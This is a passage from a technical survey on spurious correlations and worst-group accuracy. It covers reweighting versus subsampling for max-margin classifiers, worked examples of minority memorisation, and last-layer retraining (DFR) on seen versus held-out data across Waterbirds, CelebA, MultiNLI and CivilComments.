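A weight of *v* therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln *v* from *km*. On Waterbirds, reweighting gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and ln 62 is 4.1. That difference matters while *km* is small, but training on separable data keeps increasing *k* until 4.1 is negligible compared with *km*. The examples with the smallest margins then account for nearly all the loss, whatever their group, and the only way left to reduce it is to widen the smallest margin. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of three is the same as including three copies of it, and extra copies don't move the widest-margin boundary.

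These results describe the end point of training, and actual training may stop well short of it. They also depend on the loss. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one, so that the loss on a well-classified example falls as 1/(*km*)^α for some positive α. Increasing *k* then divides the loss on every such example by the same factor, so the weights still matter however large *k* becomes. They proved that gradient descent converges to a direction that depends on the weights.

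They also showed that, with imbalanced classes, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. With the polynomial loss and weights near the cube of the class ratio, the error goes to zero as the sample grows. In their neural-network experiments, which included CelebA, the polynomial loss raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over the reweighted standard loss. So reweighting can still help some models that fit their training data perfectly, but it loses its effect with the loss functions that nearly everyone uses.

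### Why it takes less to memorise the minority

The shortest weight vector memorises as little as it can. With noise vectors at right angles and of equal length, the squared length of the weights is

‖*w*‖² = *w*²_core + *w*²_spu + σ²_noise Σᵢ αᵢ²

and each memorised example adds a term to the sum. The 2020 paper compares two extreme ways of separating the data.

Take first a classifier with no weight on the core feature. If the spurious feature has little noise, a moderate weight on it gives every majority example a score above 1 without any memorising. The same weight pushes every minority example to the wrong side, and the classifier has to memorise each of them to bring it back. Some classifier of this type has

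‖*w*‖² ≤ *A* + *B* *n*_min/σ²_noise

where *n*_min is the number of minority examples and *A* and *B* are constants.

A classifier with no weight on the spurious feature treats all the groups alike. But the core feature is noisy, so in every group a fixed fraction of the examples falls short of a score of 1, and the classifier has to memorise those. With *n* examples in total and another constant *C*, every such classifier has

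‖*w*‖² ≥ *Cn*/σ²_noise

One bound grows with the number of minority examples and the other with the total number of examples. When the minority is a small enough share of a large training set, a classifier that relies on the background and memorises the exceptions has the shorter weight vector.

### A worked example

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that there are 990 majority examples and 10 minority examples, the spurious feature has no noise, σ²_core is 1, and the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal with squared length 1. If an example's score falls short of 1 by an amount *t*, the classifier can make up the shortfall with a coefficient of size *t* on that example's noise vector, which adds *t*² to the squared length of the weight vector.

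Suppose the classifier puts a weight *u* between 0 and 1 on the spurious feature and none on the core feature. Majority examples score *u* and fall short by 1 − *u*. Minority examples score −*u* and fall short by 1 + *u*. The squared length is

*u*² + 990(1 − *u*)² + 10(1 + *u*)²

At *u* = 1 this is 1 + 0 + 40 = 41. The minimum is 40.6, at *u* = 980/1001, or about 0.98.

Now suppose it puts a weight *c* on the core feature and none on the spurious one. An example scores *c*(1 + *z*), where *z* is a standard normal variable, and falls short by 1 − *c* − *cz* whenever that is positive. The average squared shortfall is

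*S*(*c*) = [(1 − *c*)² + *c*²] Φ((1 − *c*)/*c*) + *c*(1 − *c*) φ((1 − *c*)/*c*)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ its density. This is smallest near *c* = 0.68, where it is 0.462. The squared length is then about 0.68² + 1,000 × 0.462, or 463. By the definition above, with γ² = 0.9, this classifier memorises about 200 of the 1,000 examples, while the one using the spurious feature memorises 10.

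If the classifier can use both features, it does slightly better than either extreme. The minimum is about 36.8, with a weight of 0.19 on the core feature and 0.98 on the spurious one. A new minority example scores 0.19(1 + *z*) − 0.98, which is positive only if *z* is above about 4, so the classifier gets practically every new minority example wrong even though it fits all ten in training.

Subsampling leaves 10 majority and 10 minority examples. With only the spurious feature, the squared length is

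*u*² + 10(1 − *u*)² + 10(1 + *u*)² = 20 + 21*u*²

This is smallest at *u* = 0, where the feature does not help and the classifier memorises all 20 examples. With only the core feature, *c*² + 20*S*(*c*) has a minimum of 9.7 at *c* = 0.62.

| Squared length of the weights | Spurious feature only | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 990 majority, 10 minority | 40.6 | 463 |
| 10 majority, 10 minority | 20 | 9.7 |

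The core feature now gives the shorter vector. The 9.7 is an average, and with so few examples the value for a single sample would typically vary by about 3. Because the groups are the same size, a classifier that can use both features gains nothing on average by putting weight on the spurious one. It misclassifies a new example only when *z* is below −1, which happens 16% of the time in every group.

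The preference can flip before the groups are equal in size. With *p* majority and *m* minority examples, the minimum is about 4*pm*/(*p* + *m*) for the spurious feature and about 0.46(*p* + *m*) for the core feature. The two are equal when minority examples make up about 13% of the set. The best mixture of the two features changes gradually as majority examples are removed, so there is no sudden switch at that point.

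### The theorem and its conditions

The worked example compares averages for one convenient choice of numbers. Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper is a proper guarantee for the maximum-margin classifier, and therefore for both reweighted and ordinary logistic regression in the limit. It needs all of the following:

- a majority share of at least 1 − 1/2001, or 2,000 majority examples for each minority example
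- at least 100 minority examples
- σ²_core ≥ 1
- σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16 ln(100 *n*_maj)), where *n*_maj is the number of majority examples
- σ²_noise ≤ *n*_maj/600²
- a number of noise features *N* above some threshold *N*₀

Then, with high probability over the training data, the worst-group error is at least 2/3. Guessing at random would do better.

The worked example falls well outside these conditions because it has too few minority examples, too small a majority share and noise vectors that are too long. The smallest training set the theorem covers has 200,000 majority examples, and at that size the standard deviation of the spurious feature can be at most 0.06.

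The proof first constructs a classifier that uses the spurious feature and memorises every minority example, and calculates the length of its weight vector. The maximum-margin classifier's weight vector can't be longer, so it memorises at most one in 200 majority examples. A classifier that relied mainly on the noisy core feature would have to memorise more than that. The maximum-margin classifier must therefore rely heavily on the spurious feature, so it misclassifies most new minority examples. This last step covers classifiers that mix the two features, which the two bounds on squared length don't cover.

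The second half of the theorem removes the noise features. With σ²_core = 1, no noise in the spurious feature and a majority share of 1 − 1/2001, the worst-group error of reweighted logistic regression is below 1/4 once the training set is large enough. With only two weights, the classifier can't memorise the training examples. If it relied on the spurious feature, it would get the whole minority wrong, and reweighting makes those errors count as much in the loss as getting the whole majority wrong. The ideal solution puts a weight of 2/σ²_core on the core feature and none on the spurious one.

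The proof covers only layers with more than *N*₀ noise features, which is far more than any real final layer has. One step of the proof requires the dot product of any two noise vectors to be below σ²_noise/*n*⁶. Typical dot products shrink only as σ²_noise/√*N*, so this step needs more than *n*¹² noise features. The simulations show the same effect with a few thousand random projections, so the mechanism doesn't seem to need nearly that many. But the theorem can't be used to predict whether a particular layer with 2,048 features will memorise.

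### What deleting examples changes

In the maximum-margin problem, every training example is a constraint. Reweighting keeps all the constraints, while subsampling removes most of those from the majority. Many majority examples have a misleading or ambiguous core feature, so a classifier that relies on that feature needs larger weights to memorise them. In the worked example, deleting 980 majority examples cut the squared length for the core feature from 463 to 9.7, but only halved it for the spurious feature.

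Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that subsampling reversed the effect of model size. Larger classifiers trained on group-balanced subsamples had lower worst-group error on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA, where they trained whole networks, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. The two networks had almost the same average error.

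A strong penalty on large weights also helped. With 10,000 random projections on Waterbirds, reweighting worked best when the penalty was strong enough to leave some training errors. Because the features were fixed, the penalty could act only on the linear classifier. Regularising can therefore help a final layer without improving the features beneath it. Subsampled classifiers did reasonably well at most penalty strengths.

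The case for deleting data depends on the data being separable. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied final-layer retraining with more examples than features, where a perfect fit is often impossible. They considered two classes of different sizes, with normally distributed features and a squared loss. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, and let π be the share of the rare class. The usual weight for the rare class is the class ratio, *r* = (1 − π)/π. They showed that the weight which makes the two classes' errors equal is larger:

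*r* + (*r* − 1) δ/(2π − δ)

Suppose the rare class is 20% of the data and there are five examples for every feature, so δ = 0.2. The usual weight is 4 and the corrected one is 7. If each class mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, their formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the corrected weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Subsampling does worse here because it discards data, leaving only two examples per feature.

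The corrected weight exists only when δ is below 2π, that is, when the subsample has more examples than features. Otherwise, no weight makes the two errors equal. For a layer with 2,048 features and a rare class that makes up 5% of the data, the full dataset would need more than 20,480 examples. Stromberg and colleagues derived this formula for class weights, but they note that their framework can also handle group weights.

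Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask whether any method could do much better than subsampling. They make only weak assumptions about the data, mainly that the distributions vary smoothly. When one class is rare in training and both are equally common in testing, they prove that for any method there is some distribution on which the expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

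1/(600 *n*_min^(1/3))

The rate doesn't depend on the number of majority examples. Even someone who knew the majority distribution exactly would still need minority examples to find out where the minority is more likely. A simple method applied to a subsample achieves the same rate. A similar result holds for groups that share one labelling rule but have different inputs, provided the groups overlap little.

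This is a weaker claim than the one about the maximum-margin classifier. It implies that no method beats subsampling by much in the worst case, but it doesn't show that reweighting does any worse. A particular dataset is also not the worst case. Chatterji and colleagues collected published results in which subsampling came close to the best method on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, but on MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method.

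### An explanation from the tails of the groups

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, also start from the maximum-margin classifier. Their argument is about how far the most extreme examples in each group lie from the group's centre, and it requires no noise features or memorising.

Suppose there is one feature and two classes, with the rare class on the right. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost example of the common class and the leftmost example of the rare class. If both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the common class has 990 examples and the rare class 10, those two examples are on average about 3.2 and 1.5 from their class centres. The boundary is therefore about 0.85 closer to the rare class than the midpoint between the centres, so more new examples of the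 rare class fall on the wrong side. Deleting common-class examples until the classes are the same size moves the boundary back near the midpoint.

The effect almost disappears with a uniform distribution, which has no tails, so subsampling has little to correct. Ten examples already reach most of the way to the distribution's edge, and 990 can't go past it.

With imbalanced groups, the boundary changes direction. Place each group's centre at *y*μ + *a*ψ, where μ points along the core feature and ψ along the spurious one. The majority and minority groups of the same class then have centres 2‖ψ‖ apart. If *p* is the size of each majority group and *m* the size of each minority group, Chaudhuri and colleagues' Theorem 6 requires, apart from small correction terms, that

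*R*(*p*) − *R*(*m*) ≥ 2‖ψ‖

where *R*(*n*) is the distance that the most extreme of *n* examples reaches from the centre. Geometrically, this means that the majority group has spread so far that it surrounds the minority group of its own class. The minority examples are then never the ones closest to the boundary and have no influence on where it goes. The classifier converges to the one it would have learned from the majority alone, which uses the spurious feature, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error with high probability. For groups without tails, Theorem 7 shows that the classifier converges to the ideal one without any subsampling. Theorems 8 and 9 extend both results to more features.

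In this account the classifier gets the minority training examples right without memorising them, because the classes are far enough apart that even a tilted boundary separates them. The tilt is also mild: in Chaudhuri and colleagues' example with normal distributions, the conditions keep the weight on the spurious feature below about 0.41 times the weight on the core feature. Extra errors come only from the tails of the minority groups. These are far fewer errors than getting two-thirds of a group wrong, so this account probably can't explain failures as large as those on Waterbirds by itself.

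Their own experiment doesn't settle whether memorisation causes the low worst-group accuracy. They reduced the 2,048 final-layer features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to the four combinations that varied most. A linear classifier with four inputs can hardly memorise thousands of photographs, yet its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 66% when trained on all the data and 89% when trained on a balanced subsample. With all the features, the figures were 63% and 88%. On CelebA, the four-input classifier reached 40% with all the data and 83% with a balanced subsample.

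These figures show that subsampling can help even when the final layer lacks the capacity to memorise. But the comparison is with ERM, which neglects rare groups even with a small classifier, and reweighting might have fixed that just as well. The extractor had also trained on the same imbalanced data and may have memorised some of it. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the distributions of the strongest features didn't look uniform, and concluded only that tails might contribute to the success of subsampling.

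### Whether larger models really do worse

A year after the frozen-feature experiment, Pham, Chan and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They trained image and language networks of many widths and depths on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Larger networks never did noticeably worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pretrained networks did better, and a ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a ResNet-18.

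The main difference is that Pham and colleagues used ERM, whereas the harm in the 2020 experiments appeared with reweighting. Under ERM, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had also found that model size made little difference to worst-group error, which was around 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA. The theory explains why: a small ERM classifier fits the minority poorly and a large one memorises it, so both have high worst-group error. Reweighting lowers the small classifier's error but not the large one's, so large models do worse than small ones only with reweighting. Pham and colleagues also used ERM when they repeated the frozen ResNet-18 experiment, and worst-group error stayed near 50% with more than a thousand random projections.

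However, the theory doesn't predict that larger pretrained networks should improve. Those experiments trained every layer, and a larger network also starts from different, probably better features. In the 2020 model's terms, better pretraining might make the core feature less noisy, leaving fewer examples to memorise. Networks that started from random weights didn't improve with size, which fits this explanation, but Pham and colleagues left the role of pretraining to later work.

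LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable class-balancing method. On CelebA and CivilComments, giving the rarer class more weight or sampling it more often improved worst-group accuracy at first, but over long training it collapsed to about the level reached with no balancing. One would expect this collapse if the weights lose their influence as the model comes to fit the training data perfectly, although LaBonte and colleagues attribute it more generally to overfitting the minority group within the rarer class.

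Deleting data from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but made results worse on Waterbirds. The larger class in Waterbirds is landbirds, which includes the small group of landbirds on water, so that group lost examples too. Subsampling by group, as in the 2020 experiments, avoids this problem but requires group labels.

*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) gives a contrasting theoretical result for models that predict a number from random features, where the outcome follows a different linear rule in each of two groups. Making the model larger reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. In ordinary linear regression, however, larger models could do worse on the minority when the data had little noise.

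In Maity and colleagues' classification simulation, increasing model size helped the minority when the angle between the two groups' rules was acute and harmed it when the angle was obtuse. Suppose the bird and the background both point to the label in the majority, but the background points to the opposite label in the minority. The angle between the two rules is then obtuse exactly when the background has more weight than the bird. On this reading, which goes slightly beyond theirs, the simulation agrees with the 2020 finding that size does harm only when the spurious feature is the more informative one.

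Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues point out that this assumption may not hold. In their model, the classifier relies more on the background because it is less noisy than the bird. In a real network, the final-layer features might identify the bird very accurately, but only when combined using large weights. Favouring short weight vectors would then make the classifier rely less on the bird for a different reason, and their calculation of how many examples it has to memorise wouldn't apply.

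## Retraining the final layer on examples the network has already seen

The extractor in the 2020 frozen-feature experiment had never trained on Waterbirds, but a network that people want to repair has usually trained on nearly all the labelled data they have, often until it fitted every example. The easiest retraining set to assemble is then a subset of that data.

In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) trained networks with ERM, froze everything except the classification layer, discarded examples from the dominant groups and refitted the layer on the rest. Refitting the layer this way reduced worst-group error, and the results were competitive with methods that change how the whole network trains. Larger networks could then do better on the worst group, whereas they had done worse in the 2020 experiments with reweighting.

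Menon and colleagues also tried a correction that doesn't change the network's weights. A standard classifier predicts "waterbird" when the logit is above zero. The corrected classifier instead uses a threshold that depends on the background, and is higher for water than for land. This works if the background shifts the logits of whole groups by a consistent amount, as they observed. But it requires knowing the background of every test picture, and they chose the thresholds on validation data, which the network had not trained on.

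Menon and colleagues concluded that, in certain settings, the bias of a large network is confined to its classification layer. A year later, Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the features that feed into that layer, but they found that retraining the layer on the original training data gave worse results than retraining it on new examples.

### The DFR procedure

DFR has five steps:

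1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Pass the retraining examples through the frozen extractor and store their final-layer features. Shift and rescale each feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the retraining set.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
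4. Fit a new logistic regression to this subsample with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random draws and average the resulting weights.

The penalty and the averaging both improve accuracy when the retraining set is small. When the layer is retrained on the validation set, only the penalty's strength needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of that set, chose the penalty's strength using the other half, and then refitted the layer on the whole set. When they retrained on training data, which the network had already seen, they could tune on the entire validation set and also searched over class weights from 1 to 1,000, so their search was more thorough.

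### Seen, held-out and withheld examples

Kirichenko and colleagues compared three retraining sets, each balanced by group.

- **Seen data:** the retraining set is a subsample of the training set, and the extractor has trained on all of it.
- **Held-out data:** the retraining set is a subsample of the validation set, and the extractor has trained on none of it.
- **Withheld minorities:** the retraining set is again a subsample of the training set, but the extractor trained without the minority groups. The minority examples are therefore new to it, while the majority examples are not.

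The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs. The CivilComments figures use the 16 overlapping groups.

| Extractor trained on | Final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | Original (ERM) | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 55.6 ± 0.6 |
| All groups | Refitted on seen data | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 71.5 ± 0.6 | 58.0 ± 1.3 |
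| All groups | Refitted on held-out data | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 70.1 ± 0.8 |
| Majority groups only | Original (ERM) | 31.9 ± 3.6 | 21.7 ± 3.2 | 66.0 ± 1.6 | 8.4 ± 4.9 |
| Majority groups only | Refitted with withheld minorities | 89.9 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 0.6 | 66.5 ± 0.7 |

Retraining the final layer on seen data beat ERM on every dataset. Using held-out data did better still, by between 2.7 points on Waterbirds and 12.1 on CivilComments. Withholding the minorities also beat seen data on every dataset except Waterbirds, where it scored 89.9% against 90.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Kirichenko and colleagues write that it did better on every dataset, including Waterbirds.

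CelebA provides the clearest evidence. A final layer retrained with the 182 blond men in the validation set, whom the network had not seen, did 7.6 points better than one retrained with the 1,387 in the training set. A shortage of examples can't explain the gap, because the larger set gave the worse result. Group balance within the retraining set can't explain it either, because both subsamples were exactly balanced.

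The comparison with withheld minorities is even tighter, because the retraining photographs come from the same pool and the subsamples are the same size. The difference is whether the extractor had trained on the blond men. When the extractor hadn't, worst-group accuracy was 8.3 points higher, or about 15 of the 180 blond men in the test set if they were the worst group both times. The extractors are different networks, so one might have learned better features. But the one that did better had trained on less data, and its worst-group accuracy before retraining was only 21.7%.

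Waterbirds is harder to interpret. Its validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and its training set has 56, so the layer retrained on held-out data had more minority examples as well as new ones. When the training set's minority examples were withheld from the extractor and used to retrain the layer, it had only 56 waterbirds on land again, and the advantage over seen data disappeared. The extractor lost whatever it could have learned from 240 minority photographs, which may have cancelled out the new layer's gain from 56 waterbirds with undistorted features. The results don't show how large either effect was.

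The 3.2-point gap on MultiNLI is no larger than the differences between implementations of DFR. When LaBonte and colleagues reimplemented the held-out version, using half the validation set and an L2 penalty, they got 70.8%, slightly below Kirichenko and colleagues' result for seen data. They got 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, close to the original results.

On CivilComments, refitting the final layer on data the network had already seen barely changed the classifier. Average accuracy went from 92.1% to 92.0%, and worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Refitting on held-out data lowered average accuracy to 87.2% and raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, so the new layer was making different decisions. Withholding the minority groups removed 38% of the training comments and left only toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic ones that don't. The network trained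 on the remaining comments had 8.4% worst-group accuracy, and a new final layer raised it to 66.5%.

How much reusing data hurts accuracy also depends on how the extractor was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without ImageNet pretraining and got 83.4% with seen data and 85.0% with held-out data, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either. On Waterbirds without pretraining, the gap was larger, with 45.4% for seen data and 53.9% for held-out data, but both layers performed poorly. They don't report how closely each network had fitted its minority photographs, which might have explained the difference.

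### New examples from the same training set

A cleaner test would take the seen and unseen retraining examples from the same source, so that differences between the training and validation sets couldn't affect the result. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) ran one at about the same time in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. They set aside part of the training set, trained the extractor on the rest with ERM, and refitted the final layer on the part they had set aside. For comparison, they also refitted a final layer on the data the extractor had trained on. They used group DRO for both refits, and used the validation set only to select models.

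| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.8 | 44.4 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Refitted on seen data | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Refitted on a new 10% of the training set | 83.5 | 90.3 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| Refitted on a new 30% | 89.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| Refitted on a new 50% | 89.5 | 88.2 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

A random 30% of the Waterbirds training set contains about 17 waterbirds on land. Retraining the final layer with those 17, which were new to the extractor, gave a result 14 points better than retraining with all 56 after the extractor had seen them. Retraining on a new 10%, with five or six waterbirds on land, also worked better than retraining on seen data, though its results varied by more than three points between runs. These layers also benefited from the validation set, whose 133 waterbirds on land were used to choose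 which version of the layer to keep.

Nguyen and colleagues' results on CivilComments disagree with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. Retraining on a new 30% of the data was only one point better than retraining on data the network had already seen, and retraining on a new 50% was 3.4 points better, with standard deviations of about 1.5. The reason isn't clear, but one difference is that Nguyen and colleagues formed the retraining groups from the label and a single identity (whether the comment mentions Black people), but tested on all 16 groups.

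Their result for seen data on Waterbirds, 75.2%, is also far below the 90.2% that DFR reached. Much of this gap probably comes from the refitting method. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the data and sampled each group equally often. Seen data then gave 76.5% on Waterbirds and 56.1% on CelebA, while held-out data gave 89.2% and 67.7%. Held-out data therefore still does better when the method changes, and with seen data, the choice of method makes an especially large difference on Waterbirds.

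Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why seen examples are poor retraining data. The first is the zero-loss argument already discussed, which applies most directly to continued training of the old layer. DFR discards that layer and trains a new one from scratch, so every example has a sizeable loss at first. The second reason, which also applies to DFR, is that the features of memorised examples may not resemble those of new examples from the same group.

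### How training moves the features

Early in ordinary training, a network that relies on the background gets most minority examples wrong. Let *w* and *b* be the weights and constant of its original final layer. For an example with label *y* and features *z*, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the features is

−*y* *w* / (1 + exp(*y*(*w*·*z* + *b*)))

Gradient descent therefore tends to change the extractor so that *z* moves in the direction *yw*, towards the correct side of the boundary. The effect is stronger when the network classifies the example badly. If the score for the correct side is −3, the factor multiplying *yw* is 0.95, and if the score is +3, the factor is 0.05. At these scores, a misclassified gull in a forest has about 20 times as much influence on its own features as a correctly classified gull at sea.

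Training moves a photograph's feature vector by changing the extractor's weights, which also affects the features of other photographs. Suppose the training set includes a photograph of a gull in a bamboo forest. If the change responds to the shape of the gull's bill, the features of new gulls in forests move as well, and the network has learned something useful. But only the training example moves if the change responds to an odd pattern of bamboo stems in that photograph. After training, the minority examples the network has seen lie on the correct side of the boundary, but many new ones don't.

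*Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Ye, Zhan and Chao, 2021) describes a similar sequence for rare classes. In early epochs, the network assigns most rare-class examples to common classes. To correct these errors, it then has to push the examples' features across the decision boundary.

Last-layer retraining freezes the extractor and fits a new layer to its features. If the extractor trained on neither the retraining examples nor the test examples, and both are random draws from the same group, their features have the same distribution. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when the extractor trained on the retraining examples. The new layer then learns from one distribution of minority features and classifies another. The rescaling in step 2 of DFR has the same problem, since it applies the mean and standard deviation of the retraining features to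 test features, whose mean and standard deviation may differ.

### A worked example

Three features are enough to show how this causes errors. The first measures the bird, and the second measures the background. The third measures how far training has moved the example using its individual details, so it is zero for photographs the network has not had to memorise.

| Photograph | Core | Background | Individual detail |
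|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land, seen in training | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land, new | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Landbirds have the same values with the signs reversed, so the constant *b* is zero and it is enough to consider the waterbirds. The maximum-margin layer for the seen data is the shortest weight vector (*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃) that satisfies

0.5*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 1

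0.5*w*₁ − *w*₂ + 2*w*₃ ≥ 1

The shortest solution is a combination of the two feature vectors that define the constraints. Setting both scores to exactly 1 gives a coefficient of 1 for the waterbird on water and 1/3 for the one on land:

(0.5, 1, 0) + ⅓(0.5, −1, 2) = (2/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Both seen birds score 1. The new waterbird on land scores

2/3 × 0.5 − 2/3 = −1/3

so the layer calls it a landbird. Without the individual detail, the core feature isn't enough to outweigh the background.

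If the retraining set instead contains new waterbirds on land, the second constraint becomes 0.5*w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is (2, 0, 0). With these weights, the layer ignores the background and gives every waterbird a score of 1, including new ones on land.

The weights (2, 0, 0) also fit the seen data, but their squared length is 4, compared with 4/3 for the weights that use all three features, so the maximum-margin solution uses all three. The features already contained the information about the bird, but the final layer could fit the minority with shorter weights by also using the individual detail.

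Balancing the groups doesn't fix this. The constraints are the same whether the retraining set has one or a thousand waterbirds on water for each one on land. Deleting majority examples helped in the previous section's model because each one needed some memorising of its own. Here the extractor has already done the memorising, and every remaining minority example that the network has seen still contains the third feature.

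How much damage this does depends on how far the examples have moved. If the third feature of the seen bird is *d* instead of 2, the new bird scores

(1 − 0.75*d*²) / (1 + 1.25*d*²)

The score is 1 when *d* is 0 and turns negative when *d* exceeds about 1.15, so small movements reduce the margin without making the score negative. For very large *d*, the weights approach (0.4, 0.8, 0), the weights the layer would learn from majority photographs alone.

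Representing individual detail with a single shared feature is a simplification, since different photographs have different quirks. It is fairly plausible, though, because the derivative above moves every misclassified waterbird in the same direction, *w*. It is also consistent with the work of You and colleagues, who traced memorisation to a small set of units.

A more serious doubt is that real retraining may not get anywhere near the maximum-margin solution. Hill and colleagues found that the weights of retrained layers had not converged to it even after ten times the usual number of training steps. This fits the theory, which guarantees convergence only at a rate of log log *t* / log *t* after *t* steps.

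In the worked example, though, the error appears long before convergence. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights, with equal numbers of seen waterbirds on water and on land. The first step is in the direction (0.5, 0, 1), because the two backgrounds cancel out, and after it the new waterbird on land has a positive score. But the third feature of the seen bird on land soon gives that bird a high score, and so a small gradient. Later steps then come mainly from the bird on water and increase the weight on the background. With small steps, the layer starts to misclassify the new bird when the score of the bird on water is only about 0.6.

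Stopping before that point would avoid the error, and so would a strong enough L2 penalty. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that refitting the last layer on the training set considerably improved robustness when the L1 penalty was heavy. Unlike an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty wouldn't necessarily help in an example with just one shared detail feature. When each photograph has its own quirks, a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero would probably discard many of those quirks while keeping features useful across the whole group.

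### Looking for the shift in real features

Plots by Kirichenko and colleagues are the direct evidence that features shift in this way. They took the 2,048 final-layer features of the Waterbirds retraining set, found the two directions in which those features varied most, and projected the features of both retraining and test photographs onto those directions. The minority groups' features shifted visibly between retraining and testing only when the extractor had trained on the minority photographs in the retraining set.

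This is good evidence that a shift exists on Waterbirds, but not that it causes the errors. The plots show only two of 2,048 directions, chosen because the features vary a lot along them, not because they affect the classifier's decisions. The plots also don't measure the size of the shift. Removing the shift on Waterbirds, by withholding the minority groups, didn't improve worst-group accuracy. The accuracy gap is more convincing on CelebA, but Kirichenko and colleagues don't show a similar plot for that dataset.

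In a similar comparison, Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of Waterbirds and plotted the features of both halves with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The minority groups looked better separated from the majority groups in the unseen half. That fits the proposed mechanism, since training should pull the features of a seen waterbird on land towards those of other waterbirds. However, distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so the result adds only a little to the evidence.

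*Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* reported in 2020 that image networks overfit rare classes considerably. According to Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues in *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022), that paper measured the gap between training and test features as the squared distance between a class's average features in the two sets. Dablain and colleagues instead measured how far the range of each final-layer feature in the test set extended beyond its range in the training set. This gap was wider for rarer classes, and it was correlated with lower accuracy on them.

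Both measures would tend to be larger for rare classes even if training had not shifted any features. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution and a class has 50 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The largest test value will on average be about one standard deviation above the largest training value, because there are more test examples. An average over 50 examples is also noisier than one over thousands. Dablain and colleagues attribute the gap largely to sparse sampling. Isolating the effect of training on an example would require comparing seen and unseen samples of the same size, passed through the same network.

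Hill and colleagues expected training to pull the features of each class toward their average, but only for examples the network had seen. They measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between classes, on both training and held-out data. The two values were within a factor of ten of each other on all four benchmarks, and the training features never collapsed to a point, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. These results might seem to count against the shift, and Hill and colleagues instead attribute the success of retraining mainly to better group balance.

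But their measure pools all the examples in a class. Waterbirds on land are 5% of the waterbirds in the training set, and blond men are 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set. Those groups could move a long way without changing the spread of the whole class by close to a factor of ten. The measurement rules out one simple explanation, that the network squeezes every class almost to a point, but it provides little evidence about whether a few hundred minority examples have shifted.

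### Letting earlier layers train on the new examples

If training on an example makes its features misleading, new examples should stay useful only while the feature extractor is frozen. Nguyen and colleagues applied group DRO to 30% of each training set, which the network had not yet seen, and either refit only the final layer or trained the whole network further. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% with the final layer and 79.8% with the whole network on Waterbirds, 90.4% and 78.3% on CelebA, and 78.0% and 75.1% on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, both reached 69.1%. Training the whole network did worse on the first three datasets even though the researchers searched for a suitable penalty for it, while refitting the final layer needed little tuning.

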